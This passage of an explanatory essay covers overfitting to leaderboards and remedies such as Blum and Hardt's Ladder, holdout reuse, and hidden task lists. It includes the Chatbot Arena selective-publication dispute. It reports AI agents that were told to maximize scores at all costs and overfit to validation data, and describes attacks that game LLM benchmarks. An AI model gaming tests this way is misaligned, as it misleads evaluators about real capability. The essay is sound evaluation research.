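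Each list is barely better than a coin toss, but the small advantages add up, and the combined list gets about 61% of the public labels right. It is still right on only 50% of the labels reserved for the final ranking, because the public scores contain no information about them. Statisticians call this overfitting. Even an honest team overfits a little whenever it keeps a change that raised its score by luck.

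Rounding does little to prevent this. Kaggle rounded scores to about five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works even when each reported score is wrong by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. With 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points.

### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, also limits when the leaderboard reports a new score. It uses error rates, so lower is better. The organiser chooses a step size, η, and treats each submission as follows:

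1. Calculate its error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If this is more than η below the team's last reported error rate, report the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, repeat the last reported rate.

The first submission always gets a score. Here is an example with a step of 1 percentage point.

| Submission | Actual error rate | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | 24% |
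| 2 | 23.6% | 24% |
| 3 | 22.8% | 23% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 23% |
| 5 | 22.1% | 23% |
| 6 | 21.7% | 22% |

The team never learns that its fifth submission was much better than its fourth. With this step, the reported rate can fall at most about 100 times, no matter how many submissions the team makes. That limits how many different sequences of feedback the team could see, and so how many different submissions it could design in response.

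After k submissions, the probability that the reported rate differs from the team's true best error rate by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · ln(4k/η) + 1).

With a well-chosen step, the Ladder's error is at most about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), ignoring constants. When the leaderboard reports exact scores, the random-guess attack creates an error that grows like √(k/n) until the attacker has most of the labels. The table compares the two for 4,000 labels, using the best step for each row.

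| Submissions | Exact scores: how far the attack inflates the score | Ladder: largest error the bound allows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 10,000 | 31 points | 24 points |
| 100,000 | almost 50 points | 25 points |

At 1,000 submissions, the Ladder's guarantee allows more error than the attack causes, because the bound has to cover every possible strategy. The Ladder did much better than its guarantee in Blum and Hardt's simulation of the attack, which also used 4,000 public labels. Its error stayed within the lead that the luckiest random list would have by chance, about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists. Only about seven of 1,000 random lists beat every earlier one, so the attacker has about seven useful lists to combine instead of 500.

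### Choosing the step

Raising the step, the smallest improvement the leaderboard reports, screens out more lucky gains but also hides more real progress. Three improvements of 0.4 points will together clear a 1-point step, but the team cannot tell which of its changes helped, and it may abandon a good one before the total is large enough to show.

Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It compares a new submission with the previous best item by item and reports an improvement only if it exceeds one standard error of the difference. Suppose two submissions to a 4,000-item test differ in correctness on 200 items. To count as an improvement, the new one must be right on at least 108 of those, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. If they differed on more items, the step would be larger because luck could produce a larger gap.

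They tried this version on 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The rankings hardly changed. In the final top ten, the teams in sixth and eighth place swapped, and in the public top ten, three teams changed places. None of the differences between the two leaderboards was statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in this competition, so the trial shows that the Ladder did little harm but not that it was needed. The teams had also seen exact scores while they worked, so the trial cannot show whether coarser feedback would have slowed them down.

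The Ladder can still fail on small test sets. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated a contest with about 40 public test cases and 1,000 possible predictors, none of them related to the outcome. Their attacker submitted the predictors one at a time, kept the one that produced the last reported improvement, and then tried adding each of the others to it. After ten rounds and about 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, although a model with no skill should score 1. To fix this, they blur each reported score by averaging it over random resamples of the test cases.

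Entrants can also get more feedback by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar idea to data analysis in general. An analyst tests a hypothesis on one set of data, and a program called Thresholdout checks the result against a second, hidden set, the holdout. If the two results are close, it confirms only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns a noisy estimate. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of items in the holdout, n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n².

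### How much overfitting occurs in practice

Exact scores have caused less overfitting than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. Even among the top submissions, any overfitting typically changed accuracy by less than 1%. Most competitions with large gaps between the two scores had very small test sets (one had only 90 public items) or public and final sets that differed systematically. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test items.

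These results come from contests that already discouraged overfitting. Kaggle limited how often teams could submit, and teams knew that the public scores would not decide the winner. But older image benchmarks without those protections have also stayed fairly reliable. When researchers built new test sets for two of them, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. The ranking of ImageNet models hardly changed, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025).

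Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested how much feedback researchers need by having AI agents develop models for eight datasets. Some agents saw exact scores, while others learned only whether each new model beat their best so far. The second group did as well or slightly better on fresh data. On the five classification tasks, that group's scores on the reused and fresh data differed by at most 1.9 points. The agents that saw exact scores did not overfit either, so there was little overfitting for the one-bit feedback to prevent.

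Bertran and colleagues made the agents overfit by giving them the validation data itself and telling them to maximize their scores at all costs. Of the 102 recorded models, 38 then performed more than 10% better on that data than on fresh data. Limiting the reported scores would not have helped, because the agents already had the answers.

Small benchmarks remain a concern. Over four competitions in solving abstract puzzles, the organisers reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, which *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) calls a significant risk. They did not measure how much overfitting resulted, but they now use 120 tasks for interim scores and another 120 for final scores (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

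Benchmarks that report many scores at once are also easier to exploit. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, adapted the random-guess attack to four language model benchmarks. Each submission randomly split the questions between two models, and the final entry combined the most successful splits. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, 48.5% of trials ended with the final entry in first place on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When it also revealed the task-by-task scores of entries that no earlier entry had matched on every task, that share rose to 95.2%.

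On one benchmark, requiring a minimum improvement of half a percentage point cut the share of false winners from 56% to 8.4% with overall scores, but only from 93% to 67% with task-by-task scores. Larger margins also hid real gains. The false winners came from deliberate attacks, most with more than 32,000 submissions, so these results do not show how often ordinary development produces them.

### Publishing the best of 27 versions

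A developer can also benefit from luck by testing several models and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous AI responses and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena turns the votes into scores with the same kind of model that Wolfe used to rate football teams. Some developers could test many versions privately and choose which one to publish, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

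To measure the role of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The reported margins of error imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score. If a developer tested 27 identical versions with that precision, the best would score about 22 points too high on average.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the two copies' scores were within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from this kind of error. Arena put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new users vote. Arena also argued that private tests help developers find versions that really are better, and that any developer can run them.

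Arena's objection to the paper's simulation was stronger, because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the scores themselves. The paper also reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence that luck matters, although two copies cannot show how much developers gained in practice. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

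Coarser feedback would reduce this problem. Suppose Arena told a developer only when a version beat its previous best by more than 30 points. A second identical copy would do so about 3% of the time. But with 26 more copies, the chance that at least one would beat the first by that much is about 25%. Arena would therefore also need to limit the number of tests. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit such as three versions at a time.

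Arena could remove the advantage completely by scoring the chosen version only on votes cast after the developer chose it, much as Kaggle uses separate labels for the final ranking. If more than ten versions had been in private testing at once, Arena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Singh and colleagues also want Arena to publish every score, including those of rejected versions, which would let readers see when a score was the best of 27.

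### When a clear improvement is still misleading

The Ladder filters out luck, but a real improvement in the score may still not be an improvement in what the evaluator cares about. Developers receive users' prompts when their models appear on Chatbot Arena, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. If training on Arena data does make a model more popular with Arena's voters, though, its gain will exceed any reasonable step, whether or not the model is better for other users. Coarser scores also would not give smaller developers equal access to the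 data.

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem in *Strategic Evaluation*. A developer who knows that a benchmark tests maths and coding may neglect everything else, and new maths and coding questions won't reveal the neglect. They propose that the evaluator keep its list of tasks private and draw some at random for each evaluation. The developer then does best by preparing for every task that might appear, including tasks the evaluator hasn't thought of. The proposal relies on the same kind of uncertainty that Ederer, Holden and Meyer studied in jobs with several tasks.

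Each round still reveals some of the list. If the evaluator uses k tasks per round and F tasks are possible, the bound on the harm from narrow training after t rounds is proportional to

kt / (kt + F).

With 400 possible tasks and four per round, this is 9% of its maximum after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. With 32 tasks per round, it reaches 44% after 10 rounds. Using four tasks instead of 32 slows the leak but makes the random error in each score almost three times as large.

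The evaluator therefore has to keep adding neglected tasks. Truong and colleagues simulated this using the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The harm peaked and then declined when new tasks were added, but otherwise kept growing. The simulation involved no real developers, although the method depends on what developers believe. A developer who correctly guesses which tasks are on the list can go back to training narrowly. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check, as the dispute over Sagarin's secret football formula showed.
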